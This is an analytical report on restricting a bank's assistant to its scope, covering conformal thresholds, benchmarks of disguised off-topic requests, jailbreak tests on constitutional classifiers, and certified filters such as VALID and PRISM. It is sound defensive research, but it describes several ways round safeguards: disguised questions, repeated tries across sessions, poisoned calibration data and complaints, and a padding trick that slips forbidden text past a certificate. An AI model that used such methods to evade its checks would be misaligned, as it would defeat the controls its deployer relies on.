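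The adaptive update can also use labels from randomly chosen messages. In the version in *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025), the system updates only when a label arrives, and divides the step by the probability of getting one. If the bank labels a random tenth of all messages and keeps γ at 0.005, one wrong refusal cuts the level from 5% to 0.25%, which is far too large a change. Making γ a tenth as large avoids this but slows adaptation. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) shows that the long-run error still shrinks to zero if labels arrive with any positive probability, though the bound loosens as labels become rarer.

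Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a harder case, in which the system must either answer or ask for the label and never learns how its answers turned out. Their method asks for labels at random, about 464 times in 10,000 rounds. On reworded safety prompts, with about 5% of them labelled, its results were not far behind those of adaptive inference with every label. The guarantee is loose, since with 32 thresholds it allows conformal coverage to fall 22 percentage points short after 10,000 rounds. It also assumes that nobody chooses messages in response to the gate, so it doesn't cover the users in the next section.

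The bank can prepare for the changes it makes itself. Before it switches to a new model or new settings, it can rescore its stored calibration messages and set a new threshold. It doesn't need to label anything, because the scope labels are still valid. Before it adds mortgages to the assistant's scope, staff must relabel the old mortgage messages and include them in the proportion they expect after the change.

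For changes that come from outside, the bank needs enough new labels. Saeed and colleagues set new thresholds from 160 labelled examples of each kind of data. On familiar tasks, the smaller model got 11.6% of its answers wrong, above the 10% limit. On financial tweets, it answered only 1.2% of cases and got 40% of those wrong. As before, the bank's new examples must include messages that the gate refused.

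Frequent recalibration can introduce errors. If the bank draws a fresh set of 999 in-scope messages every week and uses the 961st score as its threshold, each new threshold has up to a 5% chance of producing a false-refusal rate above 5%. This may happen in two or three weeks a year even if the traffic never changes. The bank can avoid some of these errors by keeping its threshold until an audit gives it a reason to recalibrate, but it will then be slower to notice gradual drift.

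## Thresholds against adversarial users

An adversarial user chooses messages to get an out-of-scope answer and can change them after each refusal. Some want free computing or a funny screenshot, and a few want something harmful. The bank can't tell from its ordinary tests how often these users will succeed.

### Why a measured leakage rate does not bind an attacker

The argument has three premises:

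1. A leakage limit assumes that future out-of-scope requests will resemble the ones the bank tested.
2. An adversarial user chooses requests after seeing which ones the gate refuses.
3. A gate that refuses nearly all the tested requests may still answer one that nobody tested.

The leakage rate measured in testing does not limit how often an adversarial user succeeds. Suppose the bank tests 300 out-of-scope messages, sees no leaks, and is 95% confident that the leakage rate is below 1%. A user who later finds one wording that gets through can send it a hundred times and get a hundred answers. His leakage rate is then 100%, although the bank made no mistake in its test. The total variation bound doesn't help, because his messages may have nothing in common with the tested ones.

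The measured leak rate still applies to users who aren't adversarial. If 20 of the bank's 1,000 daily out-of-scope messages come from adversarial users who always succeed, the other 980 produce about 59 leaks at the middle setting, for a total of 79 instead of 60. At a loss of 4 units each, the extra leaks add only about 75 units a day. But adversarial users may want the most damaging content. At the illustrative loss of 220 units for harmful content, those 20 leaks would total 4,400 units, more than the bank loses on an ordinary day with no gate.

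### Limits on false refusals

The limit on false refusals covers only honest customers' messages, which attackers don't write. If the bank keeps its threshold and these customers write as before, the gate still refuses at most 5% of their messages, however many attackers there are.

This fails if attackers can influence the calibration set. Suppose the bank calibrates on 999 in-scope messages from its logs, and 50 of them come from attackers who asked proper banking questions that score very high. The 950th score is then higher than every honest customer's score. The gate will refuse almost no customers, but it will let through far more out-of-scope messages. Attackers have less power to lower the threshold. If 200 of the 999 messages came from attackers and all scored very low, the false-refusal rate for honest customers would rise only from 5% to about 6.3%.

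Online updates are easier to manipulate. In the adaptive method from the previous section, each wrong refusal lowers the working level by 0.475 percentage points. If the bank believed every complaint, 11 false complaints in a row would lower the level from 5% to below zero, and the gate would refuse nothing. The bank should therefore update only on labels from its own staff and count at most one message per customer.

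### OffTopicEval: direct and disguised questions

The benchmark by Lei and colleagues has 21 assistants, including BankHelper, each with its own system prompt. ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions for each assistant, and three people checked them. The out-of-scope questions are 3,351 short multiple-choice items from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and law. Each assistant received these items both as written and in a version that a language model had disguised as part of the assistant's job.

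These are some of the English results:

| Model | False-refusal rate | Leakage rate, direct | Leakage rate, disguised | Combined score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 0% | 1% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 2% | 37% | 89 |
| Mistral 24B | 27% | 0% | 24% | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3% | 1% | 63% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 1% | 1% | 71% | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 2% | 7% | 77 |
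| GPT-OSS 120B | 1% | 20% | 64% | 73 |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 16% | 72% | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 92% | 22% | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 30% | 96% | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 75% | 98% | 24 |

The 12 open models in the main comparison had an average leakage rate of 30% for direct questions and 74% for disguised ones. (The paper's text gives two other averages for direct questions, 12% and about 36%, which don't match its table.) By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku leaked far more often on direct questions than on disguised ones, perhaps because the disguises looked suspicious.

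The disguises worked less well in other languages. Qwen-3 235B let through 71% of disguised questions in English, 60% in Chinese and 38% in Hindi. The researchers translated the disguised questions from English, which may have weakened the disguises.

Disguising a question also made the answers less accurate. Five open models answered 67% to 71% of the BankHelper versions correctly, compared with 81% to 85% of the originals. Disguising a request is therefore a poor way to get free homework help, and it makes asking for medical advice more dangerous.

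Even the best scores on a benchmark with a fixed set of disguises don't show how well a model will resist new ones. Lei and colleagues devised another disguise, whose details they withheld, and got both ChatGPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a coding question that the system prompt ruled out.

### Why the combined score can mislead a deployer

To compute the combined score, Lei and colleagues average the refusal rates for direct and disguised questions before taking the harmonic mean. Mistral 24B scores slightly higher than Qwen-3 235B, but at the bank it would wrongly refuse about 2,420 customers a day, compared with about 86 for Qwen.

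| Daily cost at the bank | Mistral 24B | Qwen-3 235B |
|---|---:|---:|
| All out-of-scope messages direct | 2,421 | 113 |
| All out-of-scope messages disguised | 3,360 | 2,938 |

Qwen has the lower weighted error in both cases, even though it lets through 713 of 1,000 disguised messages and Mistral only 236. If every out-of-scope message were disguised, Mistral would have the lower weighted error once a leak counted as more than about 4.9 wrong refusals. That is not far above the bank's figure of 4, so a bank under constant attack might reasonably prefer Mistral, while Qwen remains the better choice for a bank whose off-topic traffic is mostly innocent.

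*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a method that strengthens a system prompt by comparing the model's word probabilities under that prompt with those under a default prompt, then exaggerating the difference by an amount the deployer can adjust. On a sample of the same benchmark, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's combined score from 18 to 50. In-scope acceptance fell from 99% to 73% in the results table, although the text describes it as stable. If all the bank's out-of-scope questions were direct, its daily cost would rise from 3,383 units to 4,046. At the strongest setting tested, the model refused 81% of direct out-of-scope questions but accepted only 44% of in-scope ones, which would raise the daily cost to 5,822 units.

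### Reasoning and earlier failures

Lei and colleagues also compared seven Qwen-3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning. They concluded that reasoning makes models easier to fool, but the results are mixed:

| Qwen-3 model | Disguised leakage without reasoning | With reasoning | Combined score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32B | 83% | 96% | 72 | 34 |
| 30B | 76% | 7% | 65 | 89 |
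| 14B | 84% | 95% | 72 | 49 |
| 8B | 54% | 94% | 79 | 42 |
| 4B | 91% | 51% | 51 | 79 |
| 1.7B | 99% | 99% | 17 | 4 |
| 0.6B | 98% | 97% | 31 | 12 |

The 30B and 4B models improved greatly, and the other five scored lower. The paper lists separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the two that improved, but only one model for each of the others. The training may therefore matter more than the reasoning itself, so a deployer should test the exact version it plans to use.

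Answering one question it should have refused can make a model less likely to refuse the next. In a test of a human resources assistant, researchers first gave each model a disguised question that it was likely to answer, then asked another question. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%, Mistral 24B's from 93% to 29%, and Qwen-3 30B's from 95% to 70%. The effect on direct questions was smaller. Mistral and Gemma still refused nearly all of them, but Llama's refusal rate fell from almost 100% to 53%. These models refused disguised questions much more often as the human resources assistant than across all 21 assistants tested, so the drop may be a different size for a bank's assistant.

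This is a reason to use a separate gate that scores each request without the model's earlier replies. The gate still needs enough of the conversation to score follow-ups correctly, so the bank might give it the user's messages but not the assistant's replies.

### Gains and losses from prompt reminders

A deployer can add a reminder after each user message. Lei and colleagues tried one that asks the model to restate the question in its simplest form before deciding, and another that directs it back to the system prompt. The table gives the false-refusal rate, then the leakage rate for disguised questions:

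| Model | No reminder | Restate the question | Return to the system prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0%, 96% | 9%, 63% | 2%, 15% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 15%, 76% | 11%, 27% | 14%, 3% |
| GPT-5 | 1%, 37% | 2%, 25% | 2%, 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3%, 63% | 18%, 29% | 43%, 6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 26%, 82% | 7%, 81% | 63%, 31% |

The system-prompt reminder worked very well for Llama, but with it Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would turn away about 3,900 of the bank's customers a day. In Hindi, the reminder raised Mistral 24B's false-refusal rate from 33% to 81%.

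Even a modest reminder, asking GPT-5 to restate the question, would add about 59 wrong refusals a day at the bank. If one leak counts as much as four wrong refusals, the reminder is worth using only when more than about 9% of out-of-scope messages are disguised.

Other remedies were less reliable. Lengthening the system prompt from one paragraph to six raised Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate for direct questions from 18% to 85%, but the rate fell to 71% with all eight paragraphs. The model never refused more than 5% of disguised questions. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples cut Qwen-3 4B's refusal rate for direct questions from 60% to 3%. Yunis and colleagues had better results with fine-tuning, so the training recipe may have caused the failure.

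### Adaptive users and newer models

Newer models have superseded those in the benchmark. The closest evidence for models from 2026 concerns a shop's assistant breaking its own rules rather than answering off-topic questions. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each assistant a written policy and 33 tools for tasks such as refunds. GPT-5.6-SOL played a user who could not see the policy and tried to get the assistant to break it.

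| Assistant | User with no prepared strategy | Persistent user who adapts to replies | Same, after an unrelated honest task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |

These failure rates include cases in which the assistant resisted but then failed to complete the permitted part of the request, so they are not leakage rates. They do show that testing with unprepared users can badly underestimate failures with determined ones, even on recent models. Because failures rose after an honest task, a bank should not relax its gate just because a customer's first few questions were genuine.

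Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested two checks on the assistant's actions, one written in ordinary code and one performed by a language model. Averaged over six models, the code check reduced the failure rate from 39% to 31%, and the language-model check reduced it to 30%. For all six models, the code check also improved a combined measure of resisting attacks and completing honest tasks, while the language-model check slightly worsened it for two.

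### Repeated attempts and limits per user

A persistent user can have a high chance of success even when the leakage rate per message is low. If each try has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To keep that chance below 10%, the gate would need a leakage rate of about 0.5% per try. *Gandalf the Red* therefore measures security by the share of attackers who never succeed.

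Real attempts are seldom independent. A gate with fixed scores gives the same result each time a user resends the same message, and if no wording of a request works, 20 tries are no better than one. But a user who learns from each refusal may have a better than 64% chance of succeeding within 20 tries.

The bank can limit the number of tries. If it hands the chat to a person after three refusals, the chance of a leak before then is 14% at the same rate. This works for customers who have logged in, but on a public web page, someone who opens seven new sessions gets 21 tries and a 66% chance of a leak.

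Such a limit also affects honest customers. At a false-refusal rate of 5%, a customer who sends five in-scope messages has about a 0.1% chance of three or more refusals, if errors are independent. For the Polish speakers in the earlier example, whose false-refusal rate was 20%, the chance is almost 6%. The bank should therefore connect users who reach the limit to staff instead of locking them out, and check whether some groups reach it more often.

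Records across sessions can reveal patterns that no single message would. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It said it probably couldn't prevent every such attack, so it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. A bank could adopt a similar aim.

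### Robust conformal prediction

Ordinary conformal prediction misses its target when someone deliberately alters the inputs, as *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) notes. Gendler and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2022, which *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains. It has three steps:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, average their scores, and convert the average to a position on the normal curve.
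2. Use the fact that this smoothed score can change by at most ε/σ when someone moves the input by a distance of at most ε.
3. Calibrate on unaltered examples, then shift the threshold by ε/σ to allow for the worst case.

The bank would lower its threshold by ε/σ to meet a leakage limit. Suppose calibration on out-of-scope messages gives a threshold of 1.2 and ε/σ is 0.5. The gate then refuses every message that scores above 0.7. Any message that scored above 1.2 before an attacker altered it still scores above 0.7 afterwards, so the gate refuses it. The lower threshold also makes the gate refuse more in-scope messages.

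The allowance can become too large to be useful. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), later researchers had to fix a problem with the original guarantee, and their corrected method often produced trivial prediction sets, which rule nothing out. The equivalent for a leakage limit is a gate that refuses every request.

Later work has made the method more practical. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) calculates the worst-case change without access to the classifier's internals. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses one noisy copy instead of many. Its guarantee is weaker for any single input, because altered inputs are covered only on average. The noise must also be unpredictable, since an attacker who faces fixed noise can break the guarantee.

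The guarantee covers only changes no larger than ε, so it doesn't protect against a user who rewrites the text. A small ε makes sense for an image, where someone can alter every pixel slightly without changing what the picture shows. But a user can replace every word in a request and still ask for the same thing, or change only "my account" to "her account" and ask for something different. The bank could instead measure the distance between a model's internal representations of the messages, but rewriting can produce large changes there too. An ε large enough to cover any rewriting would require a threshold so low that the gate refused nearly all customers.

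The method also assumes that the attacker alters a request drawn at random from the usual out-of-scope traffic, but an adversarial user chooses the request as well as its wording. The next section considers bounds meant to cover every prompt.

### The refusal cost of constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented attempt to resist adversarial users without refusing many honest ones. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on written rules about which content is allowed, chiefly concerning weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations and required 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

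Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four systems. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions:

| System | Real queries refused | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks on request and reply | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
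| One check on request and reply together | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 0.036% | 28 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% would mean four or five wrong refusals a day among the bank's 9,000 in-scope messages. Anthropic describes this rate as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But the drop is only about a third when measured against the study's own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%.

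The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests. At the third system's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would find at most one vulnerability almost half the time, so the final system's lower rate could be due to chance. Specialists outside the main testing programme also found attacks on the third system that worked across many questions. Once one person has found an attack, others can reuse it, so the number of vulnerabilities per attempt does not measure the leakage rate.

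The design would suit a scope gate. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and only the two together can refuse. The bank could likewise screen every message with little compute and examine 550 a day more closely. Judging the reply along with the request should also help catch disguised questions, since an answer about anatomy may look out of place even if the question resembled a banking task. Attackers can disguise replies too, though this sometimes makes the replies much less accurate. In one test, the model's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32%.

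How many legitimate requests a classifier blocks depends on how close its boundary is to ordinary use. Fable 5's wider classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and pass flagged requests to a less capable model. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that they were stricter than ideal. A session can contain many queries, so this figure is not directly comparable with 0.05%. The rate also varied widely between tasks. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on one programming benchmark.

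By August, new rules and training data had cut the biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a deliberate safety margin. Anthropic justified the original strictness by the possibility of catastrophic misuse. A bank cannot use that justification, since it would be no catastrophe if its assistant wrote someone a poem. A bank should also expect to refuse more honest users than a weapons classifier does, because ordinary customers ask for things on both sides of its boundary, such as mortgage rates and mortgage advice.

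## Certificates that hold for every prompt

Even if an assistant's measured leakage rate is low, an attacker can make it leak by finding one request that nobody tested. A worst-case certificate is a proven limit on what the assistant will do for every possible prompt, including that one. An average-case guarantee limits only the average over prompts from some source. If one prompt in a million always produces a leak and the rest never do, the average probability of a leak is one in a million, but the worst-case probability is 1.

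Many guarantees for language models do not cover every prompt. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a bound for models that check other models' output, but it holds only if later traffic comes from the same distribution as the test sample. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of harmful output for one given prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies that a safety classifier's verdict will stay the same if an attacker edits up to a certain number of tokens. Like robust conformal prediction, this certificate does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole message.

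### Domain certification

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a certificate for purpose-restricted assistants that covers every prompt. It concerns responses instead of requests. The deployer first defines a set of forbidden responses, which need not include everything out of scope. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone would try to obtain a response and whether it could do harm. A medical assistant that repeats "The sky is blue" is off topic, but no one gains from it, so the deployer can leave that response out of the forbidden set. A love poem is harmless too, but the deployer might forbid it to save computing.

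They then define two certificates:

- An atomic certificate for a response y is a number ε such that no prompt makes the assistant give exactly that response with a probability above ε.
- A domain certificate is a single ε that works for every response in the forbidden set.

If the bank's assistant had a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ and received 10,000 messages a day, all of them attempts to obtain the same forbidden response, it would give that response about once every ten days on average.

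### The VALID algorithm

VALID, the method that produces these certificates, combines a large model L with a small guide model G. The guide's training data contains only in-scope text. For each prompt x, the system does the following:

1. L writes a response y. Multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives L(y|x), the probability that L would write exactly this response to this prompt.
2. G calculates its own probability for the same response, G(y), without receiving the prompt.
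3. The system takes the base-2 logarithm of L(y|x) ÷ G(y) and divides it by N, the number of tokens in the response. If the result is at most k, the user receives the response.
4. If the result is above k, the system discards the response and L tries again. After T failures, the assistant abstains.

The optimal rejection rule described earlier also uses a likelihood ratio, but it computes the ratio for the request rather than the response. Here the ratio is high when a response is much more probable under L than under a model trained only on banking text. The system divides the ratio's logarithm by N because the logarithm tends to grow with length. Without this step, a fixed cutoff would refuse most long answers.

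To derive the certificate, take any response y and any prompt x. There are two cases:

- If L(y|x) is greater than 2^(kN) × G(y), the response fails the check every time L writes it, and the user never receives it.
- If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), the response passes, but L writes it with at most that probability.

In both cases, one try delivers y with a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y). With up to T tries, the probability for the whole system, M, is at most T times as high:

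M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

No prompt can raise the bound, because the deployer sets k and T, and N and G(y) depend only on the response.

### A worked case

Suppose k is 2 and T is 1, and consider a ten-token response that is out of scope for the bank. G gives each token a probability of 0.01, so G(y) is 10⁻²⁰. The bound is 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. With k at 2, a response passes only if L's probability per token is, on average, no more than four times G's. Four prompts might then have these results:

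| L's probability per token | Chance that L writes the response | Result of the check | Chance that the user receives it |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0.03 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Passes | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.04 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Just passes | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.10 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails | 0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | Fails | 0 |

An attacker normally looks for a prompt that makes the forbidden response likely, as in the last row, but VALID then blocks the response. The best available attack is the one in the second row, where the response is so unlikely that it will almost never appear. Emde and colleagues give the example of a user telling the model to repeat "The cow drinks milk". The instruction makes that sentence very probable, so the sentence is more likely to fail the check than if the user had asked which animal drinks milk.

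The same arithmetic explains some wrong refusals. If L assigns a probability of 90% to each token in a sentence about overdraft fees and G averages 20%, the ratio is 4.5 per token, and the system discards a correct answer to an in-scope question.

Short responses have weak certificates. If "Lima" is one token and G gives it a probability of 0.01, the bound is 4%. In the medical tests, Emde and colleagues focused on generated responses of at least ten tokens, partly because shorter ones are often ambiguous. An attacker could ask for a long answer one word at a time, and the certificate would apply to each word separately.

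### Results in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three purposes:

| Purpose | Large model | Size of guide | Out-of-scope text |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible and other text |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | The same, plus newsgroup posts on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Questions and answers on non-medical subjects |

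With k set so that the system refused 10% of in-scope samples, at least 95% of the out-of-scope samples in each domain had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, the median certificate was 24 orders of magnitude below Llama's probability of giving the same response under an ordinary prompt. Llama's probability would be higher under the worst prompt, so this comparison understates the improvement.

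The results varied more when Llama wrote the out-of-scope answers itself. The median improvement was 33 orders of magnitude, but for about a tenth of the answers the bound was at least eight orders of magnitude above Llama's ordinary probability. For those answers, the certificate could help only against a prompt that made them far more likely than usual.

For medical questions, a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ meant refusing 15% of in-scope responses. The same rate at the bank would mean 1,350 wrong refusals a day. Even if the system leaked nothing, its errors would total 1,350 units, almost twice the 690 units of the middle setting. A leak would have to be more than 22.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal before the certified system beat the strict setting. That is far above the bank's average of 4, but well below the illustrative 220 for harmful content. A certificate therefore makes more sense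 for a few dangerous kinds of response than for harmless ones such as poems.

Accuracy also falls as the certificate gets tighter. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, Llama scored 73.4% without restrictions, 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. An item counted as correct if Llama chose the right option and the benchmark's written answer passed the check, so the scores do not measure how often Llama's own written answers would have passed.

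The system did much worse on a second medical benchmark, made up of medical and related subjects from MMLU. It scored 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which limits nothing, and 14.1% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues found that some of these questions and answers looked unlike the PubMedQA text the guide was trained on. A bank's guide could have the same problem with customers' questions about a new product.

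### Setting the threshold

VALID's k is a refusal threshold on a score, which is the logarithm of the ratio per token. A lower k refuses more responses and tightens the bound. The deployer can choose k either for detection, to separate the two kinds of response as well as possible, or for certification.

In the medical test, the best k for detection was 5.35. At that setting the system refused 99% of out-of-scope samples and 1% of in-scope ones. If the bank matched those rates on ordinary traffic, it would have 90 wrong refusals and 10 leaks a day, at a total cost of 130 units. Emde and colleagues defined "best" by Youden's J, which subtracts the false-refusal rate from the share of out-of-scope samples refused. Youden's J gives the two error rates equal weight, which would again make the threshold too strict for the bank.

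To choose k for certification, the deployer sets the ε it wants, calculates the bound for every out-of-scope example it has, and lowers k until the highest bound is no greater than ε. A single example can therefore determine how many customers the assistant turns away. In the computer science test, the text with the highest probabilities included junk such as a place name repeated over and over. Emde and colleagues used the 99.99th percentile in that test instead of the maximum.

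Changing k from the best value for detection to one that gives a certificate of 10⁻⁵ raised false refusals from 1% to 15%. The extra refusals protect against prompts the assistant might never receive, so a deployer has to judge how likely a determined attacker is.

Allowing five tries roughly halved false refusals when k was above 2, and it multiplies the bound by only five. But actual leakage can also rise. If each try independently gives an out-of-scope response a 1% chance of passing, five tries give it a 4.9% chance. The bank would also pay for an average of 4.9 responses to each out-of-scope request and throw nearly all of them away. Extra tries don't help if L always writes the same response.

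### One response or any response

The certificate limits the probability of each exact response, but the bank wants to limit the total probability of all out-of-scope responses.

Suppose a forbidden answer has 17 places where either of two words would do, giving it 131,072 versions. If a certificate bounds the probability of each version at 10⁻⁵, the bounds add up to more than 1, so they put no limit on the chance that a user receives one of them. With a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰, the same happens once there are 34 such places.

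Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum would bound the risk for a whole topic, but that no one can calculate it because there are too many responses and no precise list of the forbidden ones. They use the highest single bound instead because it is easier to estimate from a sample. But they overlook the difference in their example of a risk assessment, where a deployer receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one response from a forbidden set each year. They recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹, which is right if the set contains one response, but if it contains a thousand, the same certificate would allow up to a thousand forbidden responses a year.

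The formula suggests why the sum is hard to control. For responses of N tokens, the bounds add up to 2^(kN) × T times the probability that G writes a forbidden response of that length. With k at 2, T at 1 and N at 100, the multiplier is about 10⁶⁰. To keep the total below 1, that probability would have to be less than about 10⁻⁶⁰, which is unlikely even for an excellent guide.

An attacker can exploit this gap with padding. In the worked case, suppose L gives each out-of-scope token a probability of 0.1, so the response fails. The attacker then asks for 14 tokens of ordinary banking text in front of it, each with a probability of 0.1 under L and 0.05 under G. The average over all 24 tokens drops just below k, and the combined response passes. The certificate still holds, because L gives that exact response a probability of only 10⁻²⁴. But L may write some response of this kind every time,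 and each of them could pass. An honest customer who asks for the price of a card and a script in one message could get the script in the same way.

### Certificates on a finite sample

No one can list every forbidden response, so Emde and colleagues calculate the domain certificate on a sample, which they describe as standard practice in machine learning. The result covers every prompt but only the sampled responses. A forbidden response outside the sample also has a bound, which the deployer can calculate from the response's text, but that bound may be much higher than ε.

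A certificate on a sample is also easy to obtain by other means. Any fixed filter that checks responses without the prompt blocks the same responses for every prompt, so its atomic certificate for each blocked response is zero. A list of the exact responses in the sample would therefore have a perfect domain certificate on that sample but block no other responses. VALID is more useful than such a list only if G gives low probabilities to forbidden responses that nobody collected, which depends on how well G generalises.

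### A guide without the prompt

G does not use the prompt, which protects it from attackers but also deprives it of context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that answers "Once a year." This is a good answer if the user asked how often a tax report is due and a bad one if they asked how often to shower, but G gives it the same probability in both cases. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the second answer would mention showering and be less likely under G. This should help with ordinary users, though an attacker could ask L for short answers.

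The guide may also be too weak to distinguish similar statements with opposite meanings. Emde and colleagues acknowledge this and describe VALID as "shushing" a model rather than aligning it. For the bank, the difficult cases are those closest to its business. A recommendation to take a five-year fixed mortgage uses many of the same words as a description of one, so a guide trained on banking text might give both a high probability.

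They also consider an attacker who makes L begin its response with a string to which G happens to assign a very high probability. They reply that the attacker learns only whether a response passed, and that G would still assign an extremely low probability to bomb instructions because its training data contained none. The bound holds either way, but it applies only to each exact response, as with padding.

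Even if G is safe, a bank has reason to use L as well, because L is more capable. Emde and colleagues compared L with a small in-domain model on a toy task of sorting characters. The small model produced valid output 60% to 67% of the time, and L did so 91% to 93% of the time. VALID keeps L's ability and adds only the small amount of compute needed to run G. However, the bank needs L's token probabilities, which a supplier may not provide. It also has to finish and check each response before the customer sees any of it.

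### Pretrained guides

Making the guide larger helped somewhat. Emde and colleagues compared guides with 27, 60 and 184 million parameters, and the smallest was clearly the worst. The other two performed similarly, perhaps because there was too little medical text to train a larger model from scratch.

*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 1B, as the guide. Such a model assigns high probability to almost any fluent text, so the paper's method, PRISM, trains it on 20,000 medical responses and 20,000 non-medical ones to separate the two. The two best versions are PRISM-GA, which lowers the probability the guide assigns to out-of-scope text, and PRISM-BC, which turns the guide into a classifier.

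They also tested the original VALID guide again. These are the certified PubMedQA scores from both papers:

| System | Certificate of 10⁻⁵ | Certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---:|---:|
| VALID, as Emde and colleagues reported | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, as Zhang and colleagues reported | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The unrestricted model scored 72.5% in the second study, about the same as in the first. VALID's scores probably fell so sharply because the second study's out-of-scope sample included real and synthetic chatbot conversations. A harder sample contains responses with higher bounds, and the highest bound determines k. On another set of real conversations, VALID could not provide a meaningful certificate without refusing more than half of in-scope responses. The same guide can therefore have a good certificate or a useless one, depending on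 which forbidden responses the deployer collects.

PRISM-BC's figures require careful interpretation because its guide produces a classifier score, not a probability for the text. The derivation still holds because it does not require the values of G(y) to add up to 1. But using a classifier score makes PRISM-BC close to an ordinary output filter with a certificate attached, and how informative that certificate is depends on how accurate the classifier is on new text.

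PRISM-BC does seem to be a good classifier. Zhang and colleagues disguised 100 maths questions as medical stories, much as *OffTopicEval* disguised exam questions. VALID refused 86% of the responses and wrongly refused 17% of medical ones, while PRISM-BC made no errors. The paper lists a different k for the same guide on different tests, so a bank that had to use one threshold throughout would probably do worse. On false medical explanations written to sound convincing, PRISM-BC's AUC was 0.92. VALID's was 0.80, below the 0.84 of the same Llama model without extra training.

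As in VALID, the guide in PRISM ignores the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues leave context-aware guides to future work. A detector that scores the request uses this context but provides no certificate. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* uses such a detector as its main baseline, scoring each request by the likelihood ratio between a model before and after training on in-scope text. This detects unfamiliar requests well, but the attacker writes the text being scored.

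### Limits relative to a safer model

Two other methods cover every prompt and also limit the total probability of a set of responses. Both measure risk against models that receive the prompt.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for stopping models from reproducing copyrighted text. At each token, the method blends the probabilities of a powerful model and a safe one, staying within a budget for how far the result may diverge from the safe model. These budgets add up to a limit on the divergence of the whole response. The method steers the response and never has to refuse. With a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and a powerful model of 70 billion, generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the powerful model alone.

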